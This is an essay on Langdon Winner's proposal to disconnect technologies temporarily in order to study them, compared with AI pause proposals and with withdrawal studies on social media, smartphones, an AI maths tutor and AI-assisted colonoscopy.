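# Epistemological Luddism and Proposals to Pause AI: Langdon Winner's Remedies Compared with AI Moratoria

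## Langdon Winner, the idea of uncontrolled technology, and calls to halt AI

Epistemological Luddism is a method of inquiry that the American political theorist Langdon Winner proposed in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). People would deliberately disconnect a technological system for a time to learn what it does and what depends on it. The name comes from the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, though Winner did not want machines destroyed. Proposals to pause artificial intelligence (AI) also ask people to stop a technology deliberately. They have been a regular part of the debate over AI since a 2023 open letter called for a halt of at least six months in the training of the most powerful systems. Unlike Winner's method, which was meant to produce knowledge, these proposals are usually meant to prevent harm or to gain time for safeguards.

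### Winner and the puzzle he started from

Winner, born in California in 1944, earned his degrees in political science at the University of California, Berkeley, and for some years also wrote about rock music for *Rolling Stone*. He joined Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State in 1985. In 2020 the Society for Social Studies of Science gave him the Bernal Prize, its career award. He said the prize recognised his lifelong goal of bringing democratic perspectives into the design and use of technology (Gallagher, 2020, *Langdon Winner Awarded 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize*).

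Winner traced his subject to a speech he heard at Berkeley in December 1964, in which the student leader Mario Savio told a crowd that people must sometimes put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop. The machine stood for an institution, such as the university. A contradiction in the speech stayed with Winner, that people may have to oppose and change institutions for which they also feel considerable affection. He came to think much the same about technology, and he complained that engineers heard any criticism of a technical arrangement as a wish to return to the Middle Ages.

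The book is about *autonomous technology*, the idea that technology develops by its own momentum and escapes human direction. Winner found this idea in the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and above all the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who held that technique had come to obey its own laws. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, used runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime, an excuse Winner rejected. Winner thought the belief bizarre on its face, but he set out to explain why so many intelligent people held it and what truth there might be in it.

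Winner's explanation does not require machines to have wills of their own. People have a simple picture of tools, in which someone chooses an end, picks an instrument, uses it and judges the result. In a large modern system, almost nobody has access to that whole sequence. Most people take part only at the last stage, as consumers, and have no say in the system's goals or design. Winner accepted that human beings desire, think and decide at every step, but he held that their relation to the technology is no longer the one the simple picture leads them to expect.

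In a later book, *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Winner used television as his everyday example. Anyone can switch off a set. Yet Americans watched about seven hours a day, according to surveys of the time. Parents used television as a babysitter, which none of its developers had intended, and people talked about the programmes at work and at school. One household could not change these habits across society by switching off its set. The idea of autonomous technology gets its plausibility from this gap between an individual's control over a device and a society's control over the device's role in its life.

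Winner printed an objection to his own approach from Seymour Melman, who wrote about the American arms industry. Melman thought it self-defeating to describe people as captives of their weapons, because they could be captives only of other people, and the useful thing was to identify who made the decisions and how. Winner replied that such criticisms made a good deal of sense and that his approach was one-sided, but he defended it as a way of seeing things that the usual study of interests and institutions missed. If Melman is right, a halt to AI is an order that some people give to others, and talk of unstoppable technology mostly helps those who would rather not receive it. Winner's view implies that the people at the top may themselves be unsure what they can switch off.

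### Sleepwalking and reverse adaptation

Winner argued that people end up with arrangements they never chose because they accept technical changes to social life without noticing or debating them. He called this *technological somnambulism*. The word "somnambulism" already appears in the 1977 book, and he developed the idea in a 1983 essay, *Technologies as Forms of Life*, which became the opening chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor*.

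Winner gives the example of a man driving down a street who sees his neighbour on foot and wants to invite him to dinner. He slows, sounds the horn, rolls down the window and shouts. The neighbour is startled and cannot make out the words, a car behind begins to honk, and the driver has to move on. Two people walking would have had no trouble. Knowing how engines work, or knowing the traffic laws, does little to explain how driving changed the greeting. Winner argues that people judge a technology on narrow grounds, such as convenience or profit, then later notice the other changes it brings and call them side effects.

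Winner preferred the metaphor of sleepwalking to *technological determinism*, the idea that technical innovation is the basic cause of social change and leaves people little to do except watch. Sleepwalkers can wake up, and in his view people have genuine choices during technical change but mostly miss them. It is hard to say how often this happens, because he gives examples but no count. He also gives counterexamples in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay first published in 1980, which lists open disputes over pesticides, dams, highways, food additives and nuclear reactors, so somnambulism is best understood as a tendency.

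*Reverse adaptation* means adjusting human ends to suit the available technical means. Winner illustrated it with the speed-reading courses that were popular when he wrote. Reading can serve many purposes, including slow reflection; Nietzsche advised readers to take a walk and think over what they had found in a book. A course that measures words per minute and comprehension reduces these purposes to one, taking in information. The trained reader comes to want speed, which was a means, for its own sake.

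He described two ways this happens. People who must be fast, accurate and productive at work apply those standards to the rest of their lives, where they aren't required. Organisations also tend to arrange decisions so that only efficiency affects the outcome, while the original purpose is assumed and goes unexamined. Winner did not claim that either process was inevitable, but he found it hard to see how they could be avoided in the long run. If he is even partly right, asking users whether a technology serves them well is a weak test of it, because the technology has helped shape the wants by which they judge it.

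### Technology as legislation

Winner argued that technology is already a form of legislation, because technical arrangements settle how people live in much the way that laws do. Most people who worried about technology in the 1970s thought that it needed legislation. They wanted experts to predict the risks, economists to price the damage, and politicians to distribute the costs more fairly. Winner expected this approach to prosper, but he thought it missed the main issue, which was that technology itself acts as law.

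The mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s, is Winner's most detailed case. The machine cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and collects it in a single pass, where crews of farm workers used to go through a field three or four times. Breeders produced a tougher, less tasty tomato that could survive the machine. The harvester saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could justify. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Winner reports that California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, while output rose substantially, and that mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s.

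The harvester closed most of the state's tomato farms without a vote in the legislature, where a statute with the same effect would have caused a fight. The machine's developers apparently did not intend this result, and two scholars who studied the controversy cleared them of any wish to concentrate the industry. Lawyers acting for farm workers eventually sued the university for spending public money on research that benefited a few private interests. The university answered that, by this reasoning, it would have to give up all research with any potential practical use. That is a serious reply, since nearly every useful invention makes somebody worse off. But Winner's argument depends only on the claim that a decision of this size deserved the attention people give to a law, not on the harvester having been a mistake.

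Another of his examples is better known but less reliable. Relying on a biography of the New York planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black passengers. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed Winner's interpretation of the story. Winner's general claim does not depend on this example, because it does not require intent. Buildings and buses that disabled people could not enter shut them out of public life through neglect, and designers changed many of them after an organised movement drew attention to the exclusion.

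The comparison with law is limited because a law has an identifiable author and a legislature can repeal it quickly. Winner would say that the difficulty of reversing a technology makes matters worse. He separates the decision whether to adopt a technology from later decisions about its design, and he holds that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce it. After that, equipment, investment and habit fix the choice. He therefore likened introducing a technology to founding a state, when people write rules that will bind later generations. In the 1977 book, he imagined the American founders sleeping through the Philadelphia convention of 1787 without ever discussing the constitution in front of them, and he thought modern societies were treating their technology the same way.

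Winner's argument also explains why a critic like him would be interested in halts. He held that whether we use a technology at all matters far more than how we use it, and often makes the second question irrelevant. On this view, regulators who assume that a system will run have already conceded the larger question. Many regulators would disagree, and seat belts and emission limits are evidence for their position. But someone who accepts Winner's ranking will want opportunities to reject a technology, or at least to delay it.

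### The Luddites of 1811 to 1816

The Luddite movement, whose name Winner borrowed, began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812. According to the National Archives' *Record revealed*, its members sent formal petitions and organised public protests as well as destroying machinery. The historian Carl Griffin argues in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that they and other machine-breakers of the period tended to object to machinery's effects on labour and the wider society rather than to invention as such. Their demands fit that reading. According to a textbook account, Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, they wanted minimum wages and limits on the hiring of workers who had served no apprenticeship, at a time when the law forbade trade unions. Smithsonian Magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*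 notes that the stocking frame, a favourite target, was by then over two hundred years old.

Winner called the Luddites unemployed workers with a flair for the dramatic. That description understates their standing. A University of Cambridge account of the movement describes them as skilled men, a relatively elite group whose trades had long enjoyed legal protection. But Winner credited them with judging a new machine by whether it improved both the product and the work.

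### Kinds of halt, and what there is to halt in AI

People use the word "pause" loosely in arguments about AI, for measures that differ in important ways. A *pause* is a halt to a defined activity that is expected to end, either on a date or when some condition is met. One company can pause by itself. A *moratorium* is a pause that binds many parties, by agreement or by law. A *prohibition* has no planned end, though it may name conditions under which a government would lift it. *Pacing* means slowing development without stopping it, so that safeguards can keep up. In practice, a pause that depends on a condition nobody knows how to meet may last as long as a prohibition, and the two then differ mainly in what their supporters expect.

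Most proposals to halt AI apply to *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A general model can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, unlike a program that only plays chess. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today, so a rule that names a fixed level of capability will soon apply to different systems from a rule that covers whichever models are currently the most capable.

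Developers make such a model by *training* it. They run enormous quantities of text and other data through a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure gradually changes those numbers until the program's predictions improve. In later rounds, the procedure rewards good answers or completed tasks. Training uses thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and produces a file of numbers that can be copied and run. *Deployment* means putting the finished model to use, usually by opening it to customers. A company may also deploy a model among its own staff well before the public hears of it.

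A halt to training therefore leaves existing models working, and their users may not notice it. A halt to public release keeps a new model from customers, but the developer can still train it and use it in house. Only withdrawing a model already in service would take away something people have come to depend on, and this is the closest case to what Winner had in mind.

It is unclear whether the halts Winner proposed and those proposed for AI have much in common beyond the stopping. Winner wanted to disconnect systems that people already lived with, such as the car and the telephone, whereas much of the AI debate concerns models that nobody has trained yet. It also remains open what a deliberate halt can teach in either case that people could not learn with the system running. And if the complaint that technology is out of control is as old and common as Winner found, it is unclear why governments,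 companies and ordinary users have so seldom chosen to stop a technology and examine it.

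## Winner's proposal to disconnect systems in order to study them

Winner made his proposal in the last pages of *Autonomous Technology*, in a chapter called "Frankenstein's Problem." After three hundred pages on a technology that nobody seemed to steer, readers would expect him to explain how to steer it. He knew this, and complained that the conventions of his century obliged authors to finish with recommendations. He offered epistemological Luddism instead, an odd choice that is explained by the alternatives he had ruled out.

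### Why he distrusted the usual remedies

Other writers had already proposed remedies. The social critic Paul Goodman wanted people to apply moral categories to technical work, and the anarchist Murray Bookchin had outlined a technology that would liberate its users. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse had revived utopian thinking, and Ellul called on individuals to defy the system. Winner thought all of these proposals offered something but looked trivial compared with the size of the problem.

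Winner then listed the recommendations that he supposed his readers could predict. Inventors should look for new kinds of technology without the faults of the existing ones, and the people who will live with a technology should help plan and run it. Designers should make systems that non-experts can understand and later users can change, and should count it against a technology if it makes people dependent. Above all, people should recover the old habit of asking whether a means is appropriate, instead of adopting anything that has some narrow use. Winner believed in these recommendations, and he was still arguing for citizen participation more than forty years later. But he doubted that anyone could act on them as things stood.

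One reason was that existing roads, power grids, offices and habits already take up the land, money and attention that any alternative would need. Winner noticed that the most optimistic reformers of his day put their faith in future systems, which let them avoid saying what should happen to the old ones. In an endnote he criticised the prophets of a "postindustrial" society, who inferred from new information technology that industrial technology would somehow vanish.

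Winner also thought that someone who sincerely wanted a different technology for a different kind of life would not know how to begin, because no method of inquiry covered the question. The historian Lewis Mumford had suggested a return to small-scale craft. Winner replied that the world which gave craft its meaning had gone, so a revival would only add a few items to the existing stock. His evidence was the counterculture of the late 1960s, whose members changed their clothes, music, language and drug use while the basic structures of life stayed the same. Managers were soon wearing bell-bottoms and medallions too. This is weak evidence about what a better organised movement might have done, but it does support the smaller point that people can adopt new values without knowing which practical arrangements to change.

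To follow the rule of favouring technologies that create less dependence, for example, a planner has to know how much each one creates. According to Winner, people who live inside a system rarely know this because they have stopped noticing it.

### Taking Seaborg at his word

The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission through the 1960s, responded to worries about runaway technology in a co-written 1972 book. He argued that technology is no juggernaut, because human beings made it and can tear it down, add to it or modify it at will. Winner called this idea "almost pure fantasy" and remarked that Seaborg would probably be the last person to suggest tearing down any actual technology. In practice, people keep adding technologies, eventually junk the obsolete ones, and treat the rest as more or less permanent.

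Winner objected to the words "at will". A few pages earlier, he had argued that people who rely for their existence on systems they neither understand nor control are not free to change those systems however they like. Someone on Seaborg's side could answer that people have kept their technologies because they are happy with them, and nothing in Winner's argument up to this point rules that out. Trying to switch a technology off would at least produce evidence, since satisfied users and trapped users might behave differently without it.

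Winner then conceded that Seaborg's idea had some merit, since technical work is largely a matter of taking things apart and putting them together. People could therefore take apart a system that troubled them, expressly to study how its parts connect and how they relate to human needs. They would disconnect it temporarily, making it unworkable, to learn what it had been doing for or to them. They could then use that knowledge to invent something better suited to purposes they had consciously chosen. Winner added that none of this would be necessary if the information were obvious.

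Winner insisted that he was proposing a method of inquiry and that it solved nothing by itself. In the chapter, he wrote that his suggestions were less a call to action than an attempt to deal with logical problems that had come up along the way. Penguin Random House is less careful in its publicity for the book, where it presents epistemological Luddism as his answer to the question of what is to be done.

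Winner had been developing the idea for some years. *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization* (Bennett, 2021), an essay on his career, calls it a radical proposal and finds an early version in an article Winner published in 1972. In it, he attacked technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely social effects, as too weak for the deepest questions. He quoted his friend Don Van Vliet, the rock musician known as Captain Beefheart, who had written that more is really less. The connection to his later proposal is loose but makes sense, because assessors usually ask what a new technology will add, while Winner had become interested in what people would learn by removing an old one.

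### Three ways to disconnect

In the mildest version, a group of volunteers agrees in advance to do without a chosen technique or device for a time. Winner expected them to experience something like an addict's withdrawal, and he wanted them to treat this as prime data. They would write down each "need", habit or discomfort as it surfaced, analyse it thoroughly, and then decide whether and how to use the device again. He thought the car, the television and the telephone were good candidates.

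Winner proposed a harder version for anyone who wants to reform a factory, school, business or public agency. Before changing the institution, they would disconnect a crucial link in it and study the results. Winner admitted that the most likely result was some kind of chaos, but argued that many important institutions already rest on a hidden confusion that is better out in the open. He gave no example of such an institution. He wanted participants to ask what the institution was doing in the first place, how its equipment served the goals they had for it, and whether they could think of anything better than reconnecting everything as before.

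In the remaining version, which Winner called by far the most significant, society would decline to repair technological systems as they broke down. He argued that much of what people count as growth goes into propping up failing arrangements, such as freeways, suburbs, and centralised systems of water, power, sewers and police. He suggested that it might be better to let a failing system collapse and then search seriously for something new.

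In all of these he wanted people to look beyond the machinery and examine how people depend on a particular apparatus and what routines have grown up around it, how rationalised techniques shape people's dealings with one another, and how large networks shape everyday life. An investigator studying the telephone, for example, would pay less attention to the handset than to the visits people no longer made because they could ring. Winner did not want anyone to take a sledgehammer to anything, and he ruled out any act that would endanger a person's life or safety.

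The comparison with addiction needs more care than Winner gave it. An addict without heroin and a diabetic without insulin would both suffer and report a strong need, but only the addict would eventually be better off without the drug. By putting "needs" in quotation marks, Winner favoured the comparison with the addict before anyone had collected the data. A fair investigator would leave the question open and find some way to distinguish a craving from a real loss. It would help to see whether the discomfort fades, and to ask what people can no longer do once it has.

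### A month without laptops

Winner named the school among the institutions that people might study in this way, but he did not work out an example. Suppose a secondary school issues every pupil a laptop, and some teachers have begun to wonder what the laptops are for. Staff, parents and pupils decide to do without them for one month, and they agree on exemptions before they start. A blind pupil keeps the software that reads text aloud, and the office keeps the computers that hold medical notes and emergency numbers, since losing those could endanger a child.

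For two weeks beforehand, everyone keeps a short log of what they use the laptops for. Winner did not mention this step, but without it nobody could tell what had changed. The log continues through the month, with his three subjects as headings. Under dependence and routine, a chemistry teacher may record that she cannot set homework because the exercises exist only on a publisher's website. A pupil may notice how often he reaches for the laptop to check his marks. Under dealings between people, one teacher might report more questions in class, and another that a shy boy who used to type his questions has stopped asking any.

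The biggest surprises could come under the heading for networks. The school may discover that the examination board accepts coursework only as a digital file, or that the local authority counts attendance through the homework software. Nobody at the school could change either arrangement, and quite possibly nobody there knew about both.

The dates in the log matter as much as the complaints because they help show what caused each problem. If a problem appears on the second day and is gone by the tenth, it probably came from habit or poor preparation. If the problem is still as bad in the fourth week as in the first, the laptops may have been meeting a real need, or the school may have needed more than a month to arrange a substitute.

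At the end, the participants meet to review the log. They might bring the laptops back for some lessons only, keep them but change the publisher, or restore everything as it was. Winner would want them to consider their goals as well. If the log showed that teachers had been setting short-answer exercises mainly because the software could mark them, that would be a case of reverse adaptation. The school would have to decide what it wants from homework before it could sensibly decide about laptops.

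Winner's method is better suited to finding out which questions to ask about laptops than to measuring their effect on learning. The month would not show whether pupils learn more without them, because the school has no comparison group and everyone involved knows the trial will soon end. Researchers can answer that question with a controlled study, but a school that had never tried Winner's method might easily commission a study of the wrong question.

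### What Winner took from the Luddites

Winner expected an outcry over the name "epistemological Luddism", but he kept it because he admired how the original Luddites judged machinery. On his account, they asked whether a new device improved the quality of the product and whether it improved the quality of the work. If the answer to either question was no, they held that nobody should be allowed to introduce the device. He wrote that they did what they could and earned a lasting bad reputation.

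The test is strict because a machine has to pass on both counts. The tomato harvester would have failed simply because its tomatoes were tougher and less tasty. The test also leaves out price, an omission Winner did not discuss. A loom that made slightly coarser cloth at half the cost would fail, even if poor families preferred the cheaper shirts.

The Luddites probably never put the matter so neatly. Winner credited the wording of the two questions to Larry Spence in an endnote, and pointed readers to modern histories by Malcolm Thomis and George Rudé. The questions also concern new devices, but the stocking frame was not new, and the Luddites' demands over wages and apprenticeship suggest that they cared at least as much about who controlled the trade and on what terms. Winner's two questions are best read as a reconstruction of an attitude he found useful.

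Winner's epistemological Luddite disconnects a machine because he doesn't yet know what to think of it, whereas the original Luddites, as Winner describes them, had already made up their minds and wanted it gone. Winner could not name anyone who had ever been an epistemological Luddite, "unless perhaps Paul Goodman was one on occasion".

The name "epistemological Luddism" has probably lost Winner readers. According to a review in *boundary 2* of Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work*, people now call themselves Luddites as a joke when they own an old smartphone, or use the word to insult anyone who questions the technology industry's promises. Mueller, who finds Luddism in workers' struggles over several centuries, wants the Luddites remembered as workers defending their interests. Winner's use of the word leaves out the workers, since anybody can run his experiment and nobody in it has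 to be in conflict with an employer.

### The exercise he set his students

Winner eventually tried the method on a small scale. *Epistemological Luddism*, by the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2021), quotes a 2020 interview in which Winner explained that he had given the experiment to students in various university classes. Each student picked a technology they relied on in daily life, disconnected from it for one week, and wrote down what they noticed. The class then discussed their findings.

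In the same interview, Winner restated the purpose of the method, which he admitted the book had not made explicit. He imagined congratulating a reformer, some "big shot" who wanted to rebuild the whole technological society along better lines, and suggesting a more modest test first. The two of them would disconnect from one clearly crucial part of the system for a week or a month, adapt to life without it, and see what problems and possibilities emerged.

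In his 1977 book, Winner compared modern people to the sleepwalker in the film *The Cabinet of Dr. Caligari* and thought that somewhat drastic steps were necessary to raise the important questions at all. By 2020, he was recommending only "tiny, modest steps". His 2020 restatement also leaves out the refusal to repair failing systems, the version of his proposal he had once ranked highest. This makes it easier to defend, because a reformer who cannot manage a month without one part of a system learns something about his plans to replace all of it.

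The classroom exercise has the same weakness as one household's decision to switch off its television. A single student cannot find out what a campus without phones would be like, because her friends still arrange their evenings by phone. She mainly discovers how it feels to be the one person they cannot reach, which shows how a technology puts pressure on people who might prefer to do without it. A group that gives up its phones together runs a different experiment. In 1977 Winner suggested that groups as well as individuals make an agreement in advance, and his reasoning depends on the groups. Researchers have since measured what happens when larger numbers of people lose access to a technology, which a class discussion cannot do.

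### Disconnection as a thought experiment

Nordmann interprets Winner's proposal more loosely. He reads Winner as saying that technology limits human freedom most by already being there. People argue about whether to ban new inventions while they accept cars, power plants, packaged meat and antibiotics as facts of nature. Nordmann does not think Winner wanted to escape from this world, and he expects the way forward to involve more and better technologies. According to Nordmann, Winner offers an experience that jolts people into seeing their surroundings as open to question, and a thought experiment may be enough to produce it.

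He explains this with the *dialectical image*, a term from the critic Walter Benjamin. A dialectical image combines two worlds that do not fit together. Winner's writing contains several, including the whale and the nuclear reactor he saw side by side on the California coast, and the driver who tries to greet a neighbour who is walking. Nordmann adds *Koyaanisqatsi*, a film from the early 1980s that lists Winner as a consultant. It shows modern life speeded up and ends with a rocket that explodes after take-off, its fragments falling to earth in slow motion.

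This reading explains much of how Winner writes, and it makes the method easy and safe. But it gives up the information that Winner wanted in 1977. A teacher who imagines her school without laptops will imagine only the consequences she can already think of. She will not discover the examination board's rule about digital files unless somebody tries to hand in an essay on paper. In *Langdon Winner’s Theory of Technological Politics*, the psychologist Ernst Schraube (2021) argues that technical objects always do more than their makers intended, and that their effects can strain human imagination to its limits. If people failed to imagine what a technology would do when it arrived, there is no obvious reason they would be better at imagining the effects of removing it.

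Schraube writes that Winner's theory leads to public debate, citizens' panels, agencies for technology assessment and the design of alternatives, but he does not mention disconnection. Nordmann warns that public participation does not guarantee that anybody learns anything, and he holds that people first need a modest test, real or imagined, to open their minds. On this view, disconnection prepares citizens to deliberate. That seems more realistic than Winner's hope in the book that disconnection would produce designs for a new society.

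Nordmann also suggests that the COVID-19 pandemic amounted to experimental Luddism on a large scale, since a virus interrupted forms of life that had seemed well established. Accidents can show some of what a deliberate disconnection would. In an earlier chapter, Winner had discussed the 1965 blackout on the East Coast of the United States as an example of what he called apraxia, the medical term for losing the ability to make purposeful movements. But neither event meets the conditions he later set, because nobody agreed to either event in advance, and the pandemic killed people. The pandemic also mixed the effects of interrupted travel and closed offices with those of illness and fear, so an observer would struggle to separate them. And people in an emergency are usually too busy getting things running again to keep a log.

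Political activists have put Winner's work to more practical use. In *Anarchism and the Politics of Technology*, the Israeli political theorist Uri Gordon (2009) treats it as a promising starting point for anarchists, who pull up genetically modified crops and also write free software. Gordon expects industrial civilisation to decay, and he hopes that people will salvage and recombine its failing systems, and perhaps revive neglected inventions such as the Stirling engine. This resembles Winner's idea of leaving broken systems unrepaired. But Gordon sees the breakdown as a source of materials and an opportunity for people who already know roughly how they want to live, whereas Winner wanted it because he thought nobody knew how they wanted to live.

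### Objections to the method

A sceptic could say that disconnecting a system reveals only the difficulty of the transition. If a town banned cars for a month, people would miss work and run out of groceries, because the town lost its bus routes and corner shops when everyone began to drive, and these would not return for a one-month trial. Residents would learn how a town built for cars copes without them, but little about life in a town built for walking. Short trials therefore tend to make the existing technology look indispensable. They can also make it look less necessary than it is, because people postpone difficult tasks, use up stored supplies and enjoy the novelty. A factory might run well for a month without its maintenance records and then have a boiler fail later.

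Winner could reasonably reply that he promised only to reveal the connections that hold the present world together, not to show what an alternative would be like. The missing bus routes are one of those connections, and the difficulty of changing over is much of what he meant by dependence. A town that ran the trial would learn what it had to build before it could manage with fewer cars, but not whether its people would then be happier. It could learn more about that from a longer trial, but a trial that ran for years would be hard to distinguish from the change it was supposed to inform.

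The objection from consent is harder to answer. When friends agree to give up television, they put up with the loss themselves. When a welfare office disconnects its records system, people who never agreed to the experiment wait longer for their money. Winner could reply that nobody asked those claimants when the office installed the system, and his comparison of technology with legislation rests on cases of this kind. He would be right, but the claimants would still be waiting. A better answer comes from the remedies Winner had set aside. If the people who live with a technology should help plan it, they should also help decide whether to switch it off. The organisers could exempt anyone for whom the loss would be serious, compensate the others, and agree on a point at which to reconnect everything.

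These safeguards have drawbacks. A town will never agree unanimously, so a majority would have to bind a minority, as it does when it passes a by-law. Exemptions would also multiply fastest for the systems people depend on most. A hospital could try going without its internal email, but hardly without its ventilators. The method is therefore hardest to use on the technologies that Winner's argument gives most reason to study, those that people can't do without even for a while.

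Winner's refusal to repair failing systems conflicts with his own rules. He ruled out anything that would endanger life or safety, but about a page later he named water supply, power and sewers among the systems that society props up. A sewer that nobody maintains will eventually make someone ill. Unlike a month without laptops, a collapse is not temporary. It also harms poorer residents more, since those with money can move away from a failing district and the rest have to stay.

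The most charitable reading relies on Winner's examples. He complained about ever more freeways and ever larger suburbs and utilities, so his real target may have been expansion meant to rescue a pattern that no longer works. A city could decline to widen a jammed motorway, or leave a damaged one closed while traffic found other routes, without harming anyone if fire engines could still get through. With that restriction, the proposal is compatible with his safety limit. But he did write of refusing to repair systems as they break down, and the restriction removes most of what made this version more drastic than the others. Someone would also have to decide, before each breakdown, which systems a city could safely leave unrepaired, and that decision would require much of the knowledge the breakdown was supposed to provide.

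## What has been learned when a technology was taken away

Since Winner wrote, tens of thousands of people have taken part in *withdrawal studies*, which measure what happens when people lose access to a technology they have been using. Few of the researchers had Winner in mind. Economists wanted to know what social media is worth to its users, psychologists whether smartphones make people unhappy, and doctors whether a helpful machine makes them careless. Their studies still test some of what he expected, above all that people who gave up a device would go through something like withdrawal and learn from it.

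### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the November 2018 midterm elections. They recruited 2,743 users and asked how much money they would want to stay away that long. About 61 percent would accept less than $102. The researchers randomly assigned these people to either a group that was paid to leave or a comparison group that was not.

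Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent less time online overall, and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. They also became slightly happier, with an index of well-being rising by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 54th percentile.

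The result most relevant to Winner is that, after the four weeks, people who had been away kept using Facebook less and asked for less money to give it up again. Economists often estimate the benefit of a free service by asking how much people would need to be paid to go without it, and Allcott and colleagues concluded that such estimates may be too high. The result fits Winner's idea of reverse adaptation, since people valued Facebook differently after time away. But the change was partial, because most participants still wanted money to leave again. Some may also have understated Facebook's value to justify the month they had just spent without it.

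The design also excluded from the lottery anyone who wanted $102 or more, and withdrawal would presumably have been hardest for these users.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2025) reports two much larger experiments, run before the 2020 election, that found smaller effects. Almost 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users took part. Compared with staying off the service for one week, staying off for six improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. This suggests that the average user can give up either service for a month or so and feel no worse, and perhaps a little better.

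### Two weeks without internet on the phone

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, blocked all internet access on participants' phones rather than just one application. They recruited 467 people who agreed to install an app that did this for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. One randomly chosen group started the block at once, and the other started two weeks later, serving as a comparison until then.

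Daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161 in the group that started at once, and barely changed in the waiting group, from 336 to 322. The blocked group reported better well-being and mental health, and did better on a computer test of sustained attention. The waiting group showed no change on any of these measures until its own block began, when it improved by similar amounts. When the first group got the internet back, its screen time rose to 265 minutes, still well below its starting level.

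The average gains were 0.45 for well-being, 0.56 for mental health and 0.23 for attention, measured against the spread of individual changes. The paper compares the gain in attention to reversing ten years of ageing, and notes that the effect on depressive symptoms was larger than the usual effect of antidepressants. It warns that the volunteers were unlike patients in a clinic. The comparison with antidepressants is also unfair because drug trials subtract the effect of a placebo, and there is no placebo for removing the internet from a phone. The paper's statement that 91 percent of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes is much less impressive than it sounds, because 88 percent would have done so by luck if every score had been as likely to fall as to rise, independently of the others.

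Participants were asked by text message four times a week to rate their mood from 1 to 10. In the first fortnight, the group whose internet was blocked averaged 6.62 and the waiting group 6.02, and mood in the blocked group rose gradually. This is roughly the opposite of the withdrawal Winner predicted. But only 266 of the 467 people set up the app, and only 119 kept the block running for at least ten of the fourteen days. Those who dropped out of the study had begun it with worse mental health and poorer attention than those who stayed. The averages would therefore mostly have missed any craving strong enough to make someone switch the internet back on. Winner wanted discomfort treated as data, so he would probably have asked to interview the 147 people who set up the app but didn't keep to it.

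Giving up a device entirely may also be unnecessary. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a seven-day German trial that randomly assigned people to abstain from their smartphones, use them for an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved in both groups that changed their habits. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. The trial relied on people's own reports of their phone use, which are known to be inaccurate. Still, it suggests that a complete break may help people notice a habit without doing much to change it.

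### Losing an AI tutor

People use Facebook largely for company and amusement, so researchers who take it away mainly ask whether users are better off. An AI tool often does part of a person's work, so researchers who take it away can also ask whether the person can still do that work alone.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested this in a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics over four sessions. Some had only their books and notes. Others could also use a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on GPT-4. The rest had a tutoring version, which drew on hints written by teachers and was instructed to avoid giving away the answer. Compared with the pupils who had only books and notes, those with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems, and those with the tutoring version 127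 percent higher.

Then the pupils took an exam without any help. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had one, and did not realise they had learned less. Pupils who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who had practised with books alone.

In this experiment, the plain chatbot more likely kept pupils from acquiring a skill than made them lose one, since the exam tested material they had just been practising. The pupils had not noticed the problem, so a user survey would not have revealed it. Taking the tool away for an hour did, which supports Winner's method. The tutoring version fits less well with his view that whether people use a technology matters far more than how they use it, because a change in design removed the harm. But the tutoring version brought no measurable benefit in the exam either, so practice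 scores with both chatbots were a poor guide to learning.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Experienced doctors might lose a skill they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths, including *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

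*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. For a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

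The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the software pay less attention when it is off. But even with the software on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. If inattention on AI-free days were the only problem, the rate with AI should have risen, because a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points.

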